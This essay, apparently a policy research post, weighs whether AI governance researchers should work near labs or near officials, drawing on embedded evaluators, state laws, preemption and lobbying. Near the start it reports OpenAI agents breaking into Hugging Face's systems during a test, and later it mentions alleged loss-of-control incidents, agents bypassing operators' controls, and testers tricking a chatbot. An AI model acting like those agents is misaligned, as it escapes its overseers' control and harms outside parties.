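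In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test, which led to research both near policymakers and near AI labs. On August 24, *Out of Bounds* (Mehta, 2026), a commentary for a Washington think tank, explained the incident and recommended a government response. Two days later, two METR researchers and Ryan Greenblatt, from another nonprofit, published an investigation based on material inside OpenAI. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the team had two days on site at first, and six in total after OpenAI invited them back twice. They had so much to read that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they said had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers".

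Without entering OpenAI, Mehta could say how the government should respond, but he couldn't have established how the agents behaved. Being in Berkeley presumably made return visits easier for METR, but it didn't remove the bigger constraint, which was how many days OpenAI allowed.

Outsiders may know least about how labs use AI internally. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic's own models made the ratings behind these figures. Outside groups could not have produced this estimate from public documents, and they can't easily check it.

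Policy researchers can still respond to that lack of information. In August, Fist, Khan and colleagues wrote in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that evidence supported rapid progress toward fully automated AI research, but that it was less clear how much this would speed up capabilities or create severe risks. Transparency, one of the seven areas of their plan, would give the government and the public more visibility into such automation. If Congress required that disclosure, researchers in every city could benefit, whereas a researcher who moved to San Francisco and made friends at Anthropic would mostly help their own group.

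### How company facts reach outsiders

Developers make some information available to everyone at the same time. A system card, for example, reports on a model's abilities, tests and safeguards, and a researcher in Brussels can read it as easily as one in Berkeley. But the developer decides how much to include. GovAI researchers have proposed a standard called STREAM for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities, which would make system cards more useful to readers everywhere.

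California's SB 53 requires AI developers to make certain disclosures, including publishing a safety framework. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is designed to satisfy this law and the EU's Code of Practice, and covers cyberattacks, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control over AI. Developers must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. The state keeps these summaries and any incident reports confidential, and will publish only anonymized information about incidents, starting in 2027. Researchers who want to know more therefore have some reason to get to know state officials, but little reason to live near a lab.

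The EU also collects more than it publishes. Under the Code, developers send the AI Office detailed reports on their most capable models, while the public gets a summary at most. When the Commission uses its power to demand further information, it must protect any trade secrets in the answers. A researcher in Brussels might learn from officials which topics worry them, but is unlikely to see what a company wrote.

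Lawsuits can make more information public. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and its attorney general, Rob Bonta, said the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. This is one side's allegation. Researchers anywhere can follow a public court case, and they are unlikely to hear about as many as 80 incidents from a friend at the company.

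Voluntary agreements between developers and government testers give officials early access to models. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the company as one of the first to make them. Outside researchers learn the results only if the testers share them. In August, members of Congress began asking why CAISI, the American center, had stopped publishing, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). If even Congress has to ask, a researcher based near OpenAI probably won't find out either. Knowing someone at the center might help, though its staff also have to keep company secrets.

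In a confidential review, a company shows selected outsiders a model or document before release, or without the usual redactions. OpenAI gave outside groups secure access to early versions of GPT-5 and cites, among other examples of their tests, one of virology knowledge by the nonprofit SecureBio. SecureBio, which is based in Massachusetts, is now also reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, so its distance from the two companies evidently did not rule it out as a reviewer. Distance would matter more if a company refused to let the material leave its premises, but reviewers could still travel.

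Being near AI labs probably matters most for the informal conversations in which employees share unpublished information. Researchers can learn what to ask about from these conversations, but the conversations are much less useful as evidence, because the researcher often can't name the source and readers can't check the claim. Sharing such information is also risky for the employee. OpenAI has fired three people for mishandling confidential information, according to 72news.ru's *Специалисты по искусственному интеллекту подняли бунт в ведущих ИИ-компаниях* (2026), a Russian summary of an Axios story.

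### The embedded evaluators

In September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI, the companies' chief executives, promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies. Altman spoke of "employee-like access". This is the closest thing to an official way of being near a lab, since the evaluators get a desk there and can speak with staff. By late November, Anthropic had evaluators in place, while OpenAI had signed narrower agreements.

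| Evaluator | Status | What it can see | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff in place, announced October 15 | Roughly what internal risk teams see | Narrow redactions, but no veto |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Reviewing one chapter of a risk report | Material for that review | Needs approval |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six staff to spend four months there | Selected models, training records and approved staff | Redactions, plus limits on using what staff say |
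| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks on site from early December | A handful of models and selected internal tests | Redactions, and nothing about internal-only models |
| METR at OpenAI | Two assessments planned | Records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Few details public |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Agreement announced November 16 | Model internals during training | Will publish some findings |

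Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* says METR's team has office space and company hardware but can't see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* says Anthropic encourages employees to share information with the team as they would with a colleague who works on risk. Anthropic compares the arrangement to regulators placing examiners inside large banks, but admits the comparison is imperfect. An important difference is that bank examiners have legal powers, while METR is there at Anthropic's invitation.

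OpenAI gives outside assessors less of the access an employee has. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behavior, calls its access "not comparable" to employee-level access. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, who founded a safety research group, as saying that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and none can read the company's internal messages. She thinks employee interviews matter because they show outsiders what they are missing. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment, that assessors can ask to speak with more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the program but concluded that it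 did not meet Altman's promise. That seems right for now, although the pilot could still become what Altman described.

The agreements make physical presence valuable for a small number of people. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists "a secure, on-site environment" among its protocols, so Apollo and Transluce can't do all of this work remotely. METR, Transluce and Goodfire are based in the Bay Area, which may mean that being nearby helps an organization get chosen, or equally that people with the right skills tend to live there. Apollo started in London and had already worked with OpenAI on several studies, including tests of training meant to stop models from scheming against their developers.

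A governance group with an office near OpenAI still needs an agreement to get this access. Clubic reports that even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the embedded team's work. A group with an agreement may need to send people for only six weeks or four months, which is a reason to pay for temporary housing rather than move the whole organization. Groups without one will have to rely on the published findings, which they can read in London or Washington.

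### When the company makes the decision

AI companies make many decisions about AI themselves, such as which risks a safety framework covers and, within the law, whether to release a model. Someone who advises them on those decisions has to be near the lab to be near the decision-maker. Michelle Nie Duncan of CNAS, a Washington think tank, told CNBC in October 2026 that much of the leverage over AI lies inside the labs.

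GovAI's experience is the best evidence that researchers can advise AI developers from a distance. In 2025 its researchers, working mostly from Britain, gave companies feedback on their safety frameworks and received a growing number of requests for expert input from both companies and governments. It also led a survey of experts, with the OECD, on the thresholds at which a developer should act. Most experts agreed that several kinds of stakeholders should set these thresholds, rather than companies alone. None of this work obviously required an office in California. A safety framework is a written document that a company revises over months, so an adviser in London can read a draft and discuss it on a call.

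The example has limits. GovAI isn't entirely distant from developers, since Google DeepMind is nearby and some GovAI staff work remotely from San Francisco. GovAI also hasn't published a list of the changes that companies made because of its advice, and companies may have asked for comments and then ignored them, as officials sometimes do. And a framework is easier to discuss remotely than an argument among executives about whether to release a model in a few days.

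Developers' own researchers may have more influence over such arguments than any outside adviser. According to the Axios story that 72news.ru summarized, a small group of highly paid researchers has great leverage because companies struggle to replace them, and these researchers helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation toward working more closely with lawmakers in several states. A governance researcher who knew some of them socially might change what they asked for. This is a plausible benefit of living in San Francisco that visits would probably not fully replace. But it depends on a few friendships, and the people involved might leave or disagree.

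Officials also shape many of the companies' decisions. GovAI expected much of its work on safety frameworks in 2026 to concern compliance with new legal requirements in California, New York and the EU. A company that wants to know whether its framework satisfies the AI Act may learn more from someone who understands the AI Office than from another nearby researcher who understands models. OpenAI said its embedded assessments support its commitments under the voluntary White House accord, so Washington influenced the company even without a binding law.

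The case for being near AI labs is therefore strongest for governance researchers who advise companies. Groups vary greatly in how much of their work this is. Someone who advises developers every week could reasonably want to live near them, while someone who comments on a framework twice a year could fly over for the difficult meetings.

### Dependence on developers

A researcher who needs a company's permission to keep working has a reason not to annoy it. The company can refuse the next request for data, choose a friendlier reviewer or redact the most useful evidence. Before Anthropic announced METR's terms, Reuters reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. The companies were legitimately worried about leaking trade secrets, but the facts a company most wants to protect can also be the ones that show how dangerous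 a model is.

OpenAI's agreements contain several restrictions of this kind. It approves each Transluce staff member who takes part and decides whether to grant their requests for more access. Apollo can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. That protects readers from rumors, but it could also keep a true and important warning out of a report. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI also wanted time to fix problems before assessors published them. A delay makes sense for a security flaw that criminals could use, but less sense for a finding that managers ignored a warning.

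Evaluators embedded in AI companies have tried to limit the harm to their independence. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research calls its right to explain publicly the conditions and limitations of its work an essential part of its agreement with OpenAI. OpenAI can't ask Apollo to remove a finding merely because it is unfavorable. Transluce is taking no payment for its pilot, though OpenAI covers computing costs and provides the workspace. A board committee of the OpenAI Foundation will receive Transluce's findings unredacted. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially.

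These rules deal with money and censorship better than with the choice of topic. A company can agree to publish whatever an evaluator finds about one training run and still keep the evaluator away from another. The report could then be accurate but give readers too favorable a picture of the company. There isn't yet good evidence on how often this happens, partly because embedded evaluation is new.

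Commercial ties can also develop later. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned OpenAI down. He thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work, since OpenAI's researchers are the main audience for its findings. Such work can be useful for safety, but it is a weaker basis for telling a legislator whether OpenAI's safeguards are good enough.

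Researchers who live far from the labs face less social pressure but still need access to them. A group in Washington that relies on OpenAI for data has nearly as much reason to be polite as one in San Francisco. Distance also doesn't stop companies from hiring the people who might criticize them. Frazier (2026) warned in *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs* that labs are drawing professors and students away from universities, and that society could lose the expertise it needs to govern what the labs build. Khan has noticed industry hiring much of the talent that Washington think tanks could use.

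Researchers who use only public documents are freer to criticize AI companies, but the companies wrote many of those documents and chose what to leave out. Transluce has promised to report which requests for access OpenAI declined and how those refusals affected its conclusions. If other evaluators do the same, readers will at least know what access each company refused.

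## Cities near both officials and developers

In some places, a group can be near both officials and developers. In London, the government and one of the leading AI developers are about two miles apart. California's legislature is within driving distance of most of the big American labs. Governments have also opened offices in San Francisco, and AI companies have hired more people to deal with officials in the capitals.

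### London

Most British officials who handle AI work within a short walk of one another. Parliament, Downing Street, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and UK AISI are all in Westminster. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a reprinted *New York Times* story, places the institute in an Edwardian government building on Parliament Square and describes four experts there tricking a chatbot into explaining how to make anthrax.

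Google DeepMind has its headquarters in King's Cross, about two miles north of Parliament Square, and Meta has offices in the same area. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft also have London offices. GovAI's office is in King's Cross, so its researchers can walk to DeepMind and reach Parliament Square by Underground in perhaps 20 to 30 minutes. GovAI is closer to a developer than to the government, but the difference barely matters in practice because its staff can accept an invitation from either for the same afternoon.

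London has weaknesses as a place to be near both developers and officials. DeepMind is the only leading developer headquartered there, and it belongs to Google, whose top executives work in California and may make the final decision on an important release. OpenAI and Anthropic employ people in London, but their chief executives are in San Francisco. British officials can test models, write strategy and propose a bill, but Britain has no law written specifically for frontier models. The people who apply the EU's AI Act are two hours away by train.

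London is therefore a very good location for someone who studies British policy or advises DeepMind. It is less obviously good for someone whose work depends on Congress or OpenAI, though a single office there still gives a group regular contact with both officials and developers. That may be very useful to an organization like GovAI, which advises governments and companies and can't afford a large office in every city.

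Beijing has China's central ministries as well as Z.ai, Moonshot AI and ByteDance, although DeepSeek and Alibaba are in Hangzhou. Paris has the French government and Mistral, but the EU institutions are in Brussels. Few groups that write mainly about American companies would gain much from being in either city.

### San Francisco and Sacramento

Sacramento, California's capital, is about 90 miles from San Francisco. The drive takes around an hour and a half in light traffic, and the train from Berkeley takes about as long. A researcher in Berkeley can testify at a morning hearing and be back in the office that afternoon, whereas a flight to Washington takes five hours each way.

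California has passed a law on frontier AI, and Congress has not. Most of the people who worked on that law, and on the vetoed bill before it, lived near both the labs and the legislature. In Sacramento, a bill's author is a legislator, but outside groups called sponsors often help write the bill and campaign for it.

| Person or group | Part in the bills or the state report | Where they worked |
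|---|---|---|
| State senator Scott Wiener | Author of SB 1047 and SB 53 | San Francisco district, Sacramento |
| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | Co-sponsor of SB 1047 | Sister organization in San Francisco |
| Encode | Co-sponsor of both bills | Several cities; started in California |
| Economic Security California | Co-sponsor of both bills, through affiliated groups | California |
| Secure AI Project | Co-sponsor of SB 53 | Bay Area |
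| Fei-Fei Li and Jennifer Tour Chayes | Co-leaders of the 2025 state report | Stanford and Berkeley |
| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | Co-leader of the 2025 state report | Carnegie Endowment, headquartered in Washington |

Most of the people who drafted the state report under its three leaders also held posts at Stanford or Berkeley. They could talk in person to model developers and the governor's staff in the same week without flying.

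The developers were just as close to Sacramento. In July 2024, Anthropic wrote to legislators asking for changes to SB 1047, and Wiener accepted several of them the following month. He dropped a proposed new state agency and limited the attorney general's power to sue a developer before any harm had occurred. Anthropic then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, as did Nancy Pelosi, who represented San Francisco in Congress. Governor Newsom vetoed it. The next year, Anthropic endorsed SB 53, and Newsom signed it three weeks later.

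The two bills are fairly good evidence that a governance group can be useful from the Bay Area. They aren't evidence that it would be less useful in Sacramento, since hardly any AI governance group has tried working there. Wiener also represented San Francisco, so some of his constituents worked at AI companies or worried about what those companies were building. A legislator from Fresno might have needed much more persuading to take up the subject, wherever the researchers lived.

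Being within driving distance of a capital may not be close enough, since GovAI and CFG both moved to capitals they could already visit for the day. If they were right that day trips weren't enough, a Berkeley group that works mainly on state law should probably consider keeping someone in Sacramento, at least while the legislature is in session. The Office of Emergency Services, which receives developers' incident reports under SB 53, is also headquartered just outside the city.

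### New York, Illinois and the other states

New York's RAISE Act also puts safety duties on frontier developers. Its main sponsors, Assemblymember Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes, both represent New York City, but the legislature meets in Albany, about 150 miles north. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law. She assigned oversight of developers to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which is based in Manhattan. A researcher who wants to follow how the state applies the law may therefore be better off in New York City than in Albany.

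Illinois legislators took up their own frontier AI bill, SB 315, in Springfield, about 200 miles from Chicago and far from any frontier developer's headquarters. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah, withdrew a bill earlier this year that would have made AI companies publish safety protocols, report incidents and protect employees who disclose problems. Keith reports that he plans to bring it back in the coming session. Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law in 2026, although a technology trade group had asked him to veto it.

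That trade group, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). CCIA wants a single national standard, so it has a reason to emphasize the number of state bills, and most of them have little to do with frontier developers. But even a few serious bills each year are too many for a research group to follow by opening offices near each legislature. The realistic options are to travel, hold calls with legislators' staff, or write model text that several states can use.

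When states copy each other's laws, the first capital to act matters more. OpenAI is pursuing what its top lobbyist, Chris Lehane, calls "reverse federalism", in which large states adopt similar rules and create a national standard in practice. Curi (2026), in *OpenAI expands policy team amid legislative headwinds*, presents this strategy as a way around Congress's failure to pass technology laws, and reports that OpenAI influenced the laws in both California and New York. If other states keep borrowing from California, an edit that a researcher gets into a bill in Sacramento could end up in several other states' laws. This makes the case for governance research in the Bay Area stronger than California's population alone would suggest, but it depends on legislators elsewhere continuing to copy and on Congress allowing them to.

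### Whether Congress will override state laws

Congress could make state capitals much less important by passing a law that preempts, or overrides, state AI laws. So far it has refused. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill.

The Trump administration has also tried to limit state AI laws without Congress. The December 2025 order created the task force to challenge state laws in court and barred states with "onerous" AI laws from some federal broadband money. In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a proposed statement that federal rules already override conflicting state laws such as Colorado's AI Act. Broadband Breakfast reports that the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, replied that the commission had no authority to do this. Colorado had already replaced its act with a weaker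 one in May, while lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department were still undecided. A state may therefore weaken its AI law without a federal statute, although Colorado's legislators had other reasons to revise a law that many businesses disliked.

The main bill in Congress has changed a great deal in six months. In June, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft that would preempt state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In July they introduced it as the FRONTIER Act, which covers developers that train models using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. The July text would stop states from placing new obligations on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting. States could still make rules for businesses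 and people who use AI, protect children and decide what their own agencies buy.

On November 19, Trahan proposed "floor preemption" instead. Federal law would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in place. If Congress required developers to report serious incidents within a week, New York's 72-hour deadline would stand, but the federal rule would replace California's 15-day deadline. Deadlines are easy to rank, but courts or an agency would have to settle many harder disputes, such as whether a strict audit every three years protects people more than a looser one every year.

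The version that passes would determine how much of a group's work belongs in state capitals.

| Outcome | Where frontier safety rules get written | Effect on the case for working near state capitals |
|---|---|---|
| No federal law | State capitals | Stays about as strong as it is now |
| Federal floor | Washington, with stricter rules possible in the states | Remains fairly strong |
| Three-year ban on new state obligations | Washington | Much weaker for frontier safety, but not for other uses of AI |

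A floor looks more likely than it did in the summer because Democrats won both chambers in November. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not yet agreed to her changes. They also note that Democrats will hold 30 governorships and have taken full control of six more states, so new state bills could move faster than federal ones. On November 22, the National Governors Association asked Congress to leave states free to protect consumers, workers and children, according to PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*. But the governors agreed that Washington should oversee national and international risks, which presumably include frontier safety.

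A federal law may not come soon in any form. At a panel on December 1, Fiefia and Alan Butler, EPIC's director, doubted that a comprehensive one would pass within a year. Matt Schruers, the head of CCIA, expected some movement but questioned how comprehensive it would be. Fiefia objected to even a temporary ban, saying "Three years is a lifetime in AI." A group that commits to one city for five years because of the current FRONTIER Act is taking a considerable risk, since the bill's most important clause has changed once since July.

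### Government offices in San Francisco

Several governments have put staff near the developers. The US testing center, CAISSI, has offices in Washington and downtown San Francisco, according to NIST's *Careers at CAISSI*. (Its name follows President Trump's order of September 29, which replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026).) The center is the industry's main federal contact for testing, and most of its work is in person, so some staff presumably work from the San Francisco office.

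The center had the same two offices in December 2025, when NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* invited engineers and scientists to get in touch. By the end of September 2026, none of its six teams was hiring.

Governance researchers in the Bay Area can get to know federal officials at this office, but those officials mostly measure what models can do and don't write export rules or draft bills. Their independence from Washington may also be shrinking. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had recently asked the center's leaders to report informally to a White House office, according to ABC News. Critics worry that politics could alter or mute the center's findings, while others think the center might gain prominence and money. A researcher who wants to know what the center will do next would probably learn more in Washington.

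The San Francisco office may still be useful to someone who works on standards. The center has stopped publishing reports on how safely some models perform, but it still issues guidance. In October, the center and two security agencies released ten voluntary practices for handling incidents in which AI agents bypass their operators' controls during training or testing. Members of a consortium run by the center's parent agency commented on the practices, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. A researcher could have contributed to that document from any city.

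The European Union opened a San Francisco office in September 2022 under Gerard de Graaf, a Commission official who had worked on its major laws for online platforms. The office is part of the EU's diplomatic mission to the United States and was meant mainly to deal with technology companies and American officials. It can explain European rules to developers and relay their complaints. But the AI Office supervises frontier models from Brussels, so a researcher who wants to discuss an evaluation or a fine still has to talk to people there.

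#### The British office

There is little sign that UK AISI's San Francisco office became what the government had planned. In May 2024, the government said the office would open that summer (Landi, 2024, *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco office*). Government Technology's *UK AI Safety Institute to expand to San Francisco* reported that it would start with a technical team under a research director. In the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024), its chair, Ian Hogarth, wrote that jobs at the office would open soon. The institute wanted to be near the Bay Area's talent and labs and to work closely with its American counterpart.

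Two years later, in June 2026, Built In's *AI Security Institute*, a jobs page, listed four recent openings at the institute, all in London. The AI Security Institute's *Misuse Red Team*, an advertisement that closed on September 30, offered a place in the London office or, where possible, in government offices in six other British cities, but not in San Francisco. The team attacks the safeguards on frontier models and shares its findings with Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind, so one might expect it to be based near the labs.

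The institute's list of announcements includes the plan for the office but, up to February 2026, no headline about its opening. A few people may still work there, since job advertisements show only where an organization is growing and wouldn't include staff on loan or in liaison roles. But if the office is open, the institute evidently does most of its hiring elsewhere.

There are several possible reasons. A new government took office in Britain in July 2024, six weeks after the announcement, and may have had other priorities. The institute's top advertised salary is £145,000, which is high for a British civil servant but not for an experienced AI researcher in San Francisco. Its American partner has changed its name twice and lost much of its leadership, which weakens one of the original reasons for the office.

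The institute may also have needed the office less than it expected. In November and December 2024, it published results from pre-release tests of a new Claude model from Anthropic and of OpenAI's o1, which it had run with its American counterpart. In its September advertisement, it promised new staff early access to several frontier models. If people in London can get that access, then even technical testers may not have to live near the labs, at least when they work for a government. That would weaken the case for being near labs, because closeness to developers seemed most useful for testing models. A small nonprofit can't count on the same access, since companies have much stronger reasons to cooperate with a British state institution than with a charity.

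### Developers in the capitals

Companies have been moving closer to officials. Google and Meta have employed policy staff in Washington and Brussels for many years. OpenAI and Anthropic started more recently, but both now have people in Washington and London, and OpenAI also has an office in Brussels. Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, a Norwegian summary of a *Financial Times* story, reports that lobbyists and political experts see the industry building a more permanent presence in Washington.

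Federal lobbying reports show how quickly OpenAI and Anthropic have grown there.

| Company | First quarter of 2026 | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | about $7.0 million | $5.99 million | $5.9 million |
| Anthropic | $1.56 million | $1.97 million | $2.11 million |
| OpenAI | $1.02 million | $1.20 million | $1.53 million |

The second-quarter figures come from Stan's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026). Meta's third-quarter figure comes from Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026), and the other two third-quarter figures come from Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). The first-quarter figures follow from half-year totals for Anthropic and OpenAI, and from Meta's reported 15% fall in the second quarter.

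Anthropic and OpenAI together spent about $9.4 million on lobbying in nine months, over 50% more than in all of 2025. That is close to CAISSI's annual budget, and enough to pay about 70 Horizon fellows $130,000 each. Meta still spends more than both combined, but it lobbies on many subjects other than AI.

*Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), by the government watchdog POGO, put third-quarter lobbying spending by OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia at about $7.5 million, but the amounts in their three filings add up to only $5.79 million. Infobae attributes the gap to different accounting methods, since Nvidia reports under tax rules and the other two use the definition in the lobbying law. Both totals are records for the companies. None of these figures includes campaign donations. Those for Anthropic and OpenAI also leave out lobbying in state capitals, which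 the tax rules Nvidia follows would count.

The filings also list what the companies discussed. Anthropic's subjects included chip exports, children's online safety and who should pay for data centers' electricity. UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent record sums on lobbying in the US* (2026) reports that OpenAI lobbied on copyright, cybersecurity tests of frontier models and oversight of AI safety. It also sought antitrust protection for companies that share information with one another. OpenAI contacted Congress, the White House, the Departments of Commerce and State, and the Small Business Administration. Governance researchers work on many of the same questions, so an aide who needs help with one can easily ask a company's lobbyist instead of a think tank.

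OpenAI has been hiring for state capitals too. In September, it announced three additions to its policy team:

- Jessica Schumer covers policy in the Northeast. She was chief of staff at President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers and later led Amazon's policy work in New York. Her father leads the Senate Democrats, who will be in the majority from January.
- Caulder Harvill-Childs covers the Southeast. He worked for the Republican speaker of Georgia's House of Representatives and then managed public policy for Meta.
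- Thomas MacLellan handles state policy on cyber defense, after more than twenty years that included time at the National Governors Association and several security companies.

British politicians have made similar moves. George Osborne, a former chancellor of the exchequer, joined OpenAI in London, and Rishi Sunak, the former prime minister whose government created UK AISI, became an adviser to Anthropic.

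Companies would have little reason to pay for all this if phone calls and occasional flights were enough. They want influence rather than good research questions, but they share some problems with governance researchers, such as hearing about a draft early and getting a busy aide to read something. Their spending is therefore some evidence that being close to officials is valuable, though it can't show how valuable it would be to a group without Meta's money. OpenAI's regional hires also suggest that one office in Washington isn't enough for a company that cares about state law.

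### What the companies' staff bring with them

This hiring could make it less necessary for governance researchers to live near the labs, depending on whom the companies send to Washington. If OpenAI's staff there include people who understand how the company tests its models, a researcher in the city can meet them in person.

None of OpenAI's three new state hires has a background in training models. MacLellan has relevant technical experience in cybersecurity, but Schumer and Harvill-Childs mainly bring connections and knowledge of government and politics. They can tell a researcher what OpenAI thinks of an audit requirement and perhaps why. They are much less likely to know how a particular safety test went wrong, and might not be allowed to discuss it if they did.

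Anthropic has combined education and advocacy more openly. In the autumn it advertised for someone to run a program for candidates in the 2028 presidential election. *Anthropic is launching a 'presidential engagement' effort to advise candidates* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the program will offer "AI policy education" to candidates in both parties on equal terms. The same team will help set Anthropic's political strategy and run its political funding. Bruce Freed of the Center for Political Accountability, a nonpartisan group, saw the program as an attempt to shape or prevent regulation. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has publicly called for more regulation, so the aim is probably more to shape the rules than to prevent them. But even if the information is accurate, candidates will be getting it from an interested party, because the team that teaches them also handles donations.

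Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safety, told POGO that all of the money is on the side of no regulation. It would be fairer to say that nearly all of it comes from businesses that the rules would affect, since POGO notes that companies' positions differ and some favor more oversight. Officials can still learn a lot from those businesses. For example, a company that asks for antitrust protection may explain to Commerce officials why developers hesitate to warn one another about a dangerous flaw, which an outside researcher might never have thought of.

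Company policy staff in Washington can also arrange calls between researchers they trust and engineers in San Francisco. A call may be enough for a researcher with a few specific questions. It works less well for one who doesn't yet know what to ask, because company staff choose the engineer and often join the call.

Governments get more independent knowledge when they hire people who used to work at the labs. When Hogarth arrived in June 2023, the British technology department had one AI researcher. Within a year, the institute had more than 30 technical staff. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, came from OpenAI, and Geoffrey Irving, its chief scientist, had worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Former lab employees know how a lab makes decisions and no longer have to defend its position, although they may still have friends or shares there and have to keep its secrets. A governance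 researcher in London who knows them can learn which questions are worth asking without living near any lab.

Washington has less of this. CAISI employs technical experts, but it is small, recently lost staff and is split between two cities. The AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, a new House group with more than two dozen members, plans to help Congress respond quickly when an AI system malfunctions, using its members' contacts in industry, government and the intelligence agencies. If most of the people they call after an incident work for the company responsible, they will need someone else to check the answers. Researchers in Washington are well placed to do this if they know enough about how labs work to notice when something is missing from those answers.

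## Weighing officials against developers when choosing a location

A group that advises Congress and also comments on developers' safety frameworks has reasons to be in two cities, but it can often afford only one office. Its choice should depend partly on how much of each kind of work it does. *Research Fellow*, a GovAI job advertisement, contains a similar rule for individual researchers. GovAI usually wants researchers in London or Washington but will consider people elsewhere, such as in the Bay Area. Its preference is stronger for those who focus heavily on government policy, who should ideally live in or near the relevant capital. The advertisement has no matching rule for people who advise AI companies.

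### A simple model

Suppose a group spends a share *s*<sub>k</sub> of its effort on each kind of work *k*, so that the shares add up to 1. The other terms are in dollars per researcher per year, for a city *c*:

- *O*<sub>k</sub>(*c*) is what work of kind *k* gains there from officials.
- *D*<sub>k</sub>(*c*) is what it gains there from developers.
- *T*(*c*) is the gain from local talent, meaning better or faster hiring.
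- *R*(*c*) is rent and *W*(*c*) is pay.
- *M*(*c*) is the cost of coordinating staff in different places, which is zero for a group with one office.

The city's value to the group is then

*V*(*c*) = Σ *s*<sub>k</sub> [*O*<sub>k</sub>(*c*) + *D*<sub>k</sub>(*c*)] + *T*(*c*) − *R*(*c*) − *W*(*c*) − *M*(*c*)

where Σ means adding up over all the kinds of work. A gain is the most a well-informed funder would pay for the improvement in a researcher's work, compared with doing it in a city with neither officials nor developers. Nobody has measured these gains for governance research, so the model is mainly useful for seeing which guesses matter.

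A single office in a policy city *P* beats one in a lab city *L* when *V*(*P*) is larger than *V*(*L*). Rearranging gives

Σ *s*<sub>k</sub> [*O*<sub>k</sub>(*P*) − *O*<sub>k</sub>(*L*)] + [*T*(*P*) − *T*(*L*)] + [*R*(*L*) + *W*(*L*) − *R*(*P*) − *W*(*P*)] > Σ *s*<sub>k</sub> [*D*<sub>k</sub>(*L*) − *D*<sub>k</sub>(*P*)]

The left side includes the extra gain from officials, any hiring advantage, and any saving on rent and pay. The right side is the contact with developers that the group gives up. The weak policy-proximity claim is only about how the officials term compares with the developers term. Someone could accept it and still choose San Francisco because the people they want to hire live there, or reject it and choose Washington because it is cheaper.

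Suppose a group does two kinds of work. Each policy researcher is worth *a* dollars more in the policy city, and everyone else is worth *b* dollars more in the lab city, after counting talent and costs. If a share *s* of the staff do policy work, the policy city is the better choice when *sa* > (1 − *s*)*b*, which means *s* > *b*/(*a* + *b*). If *a* and *b* are equal, more than half of the staff must do policy work for the policy city to be better. If *a* is twice *b*, the share only has to be more than a third.

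A second office is worth opening when it adds more value to the work of the people who move there than it adds in coordination costs. If the work of *n* people would each year be worth *A* dollars more per person in the second city, and running two offices costs an extra *F* dollars a year, the condition is *nA* > *F*, or *n* > *F*/*A*. Much of *F* doesn't depend on how many people move, so a small group will rarely meet this condition.

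### Rent and pay in three cities

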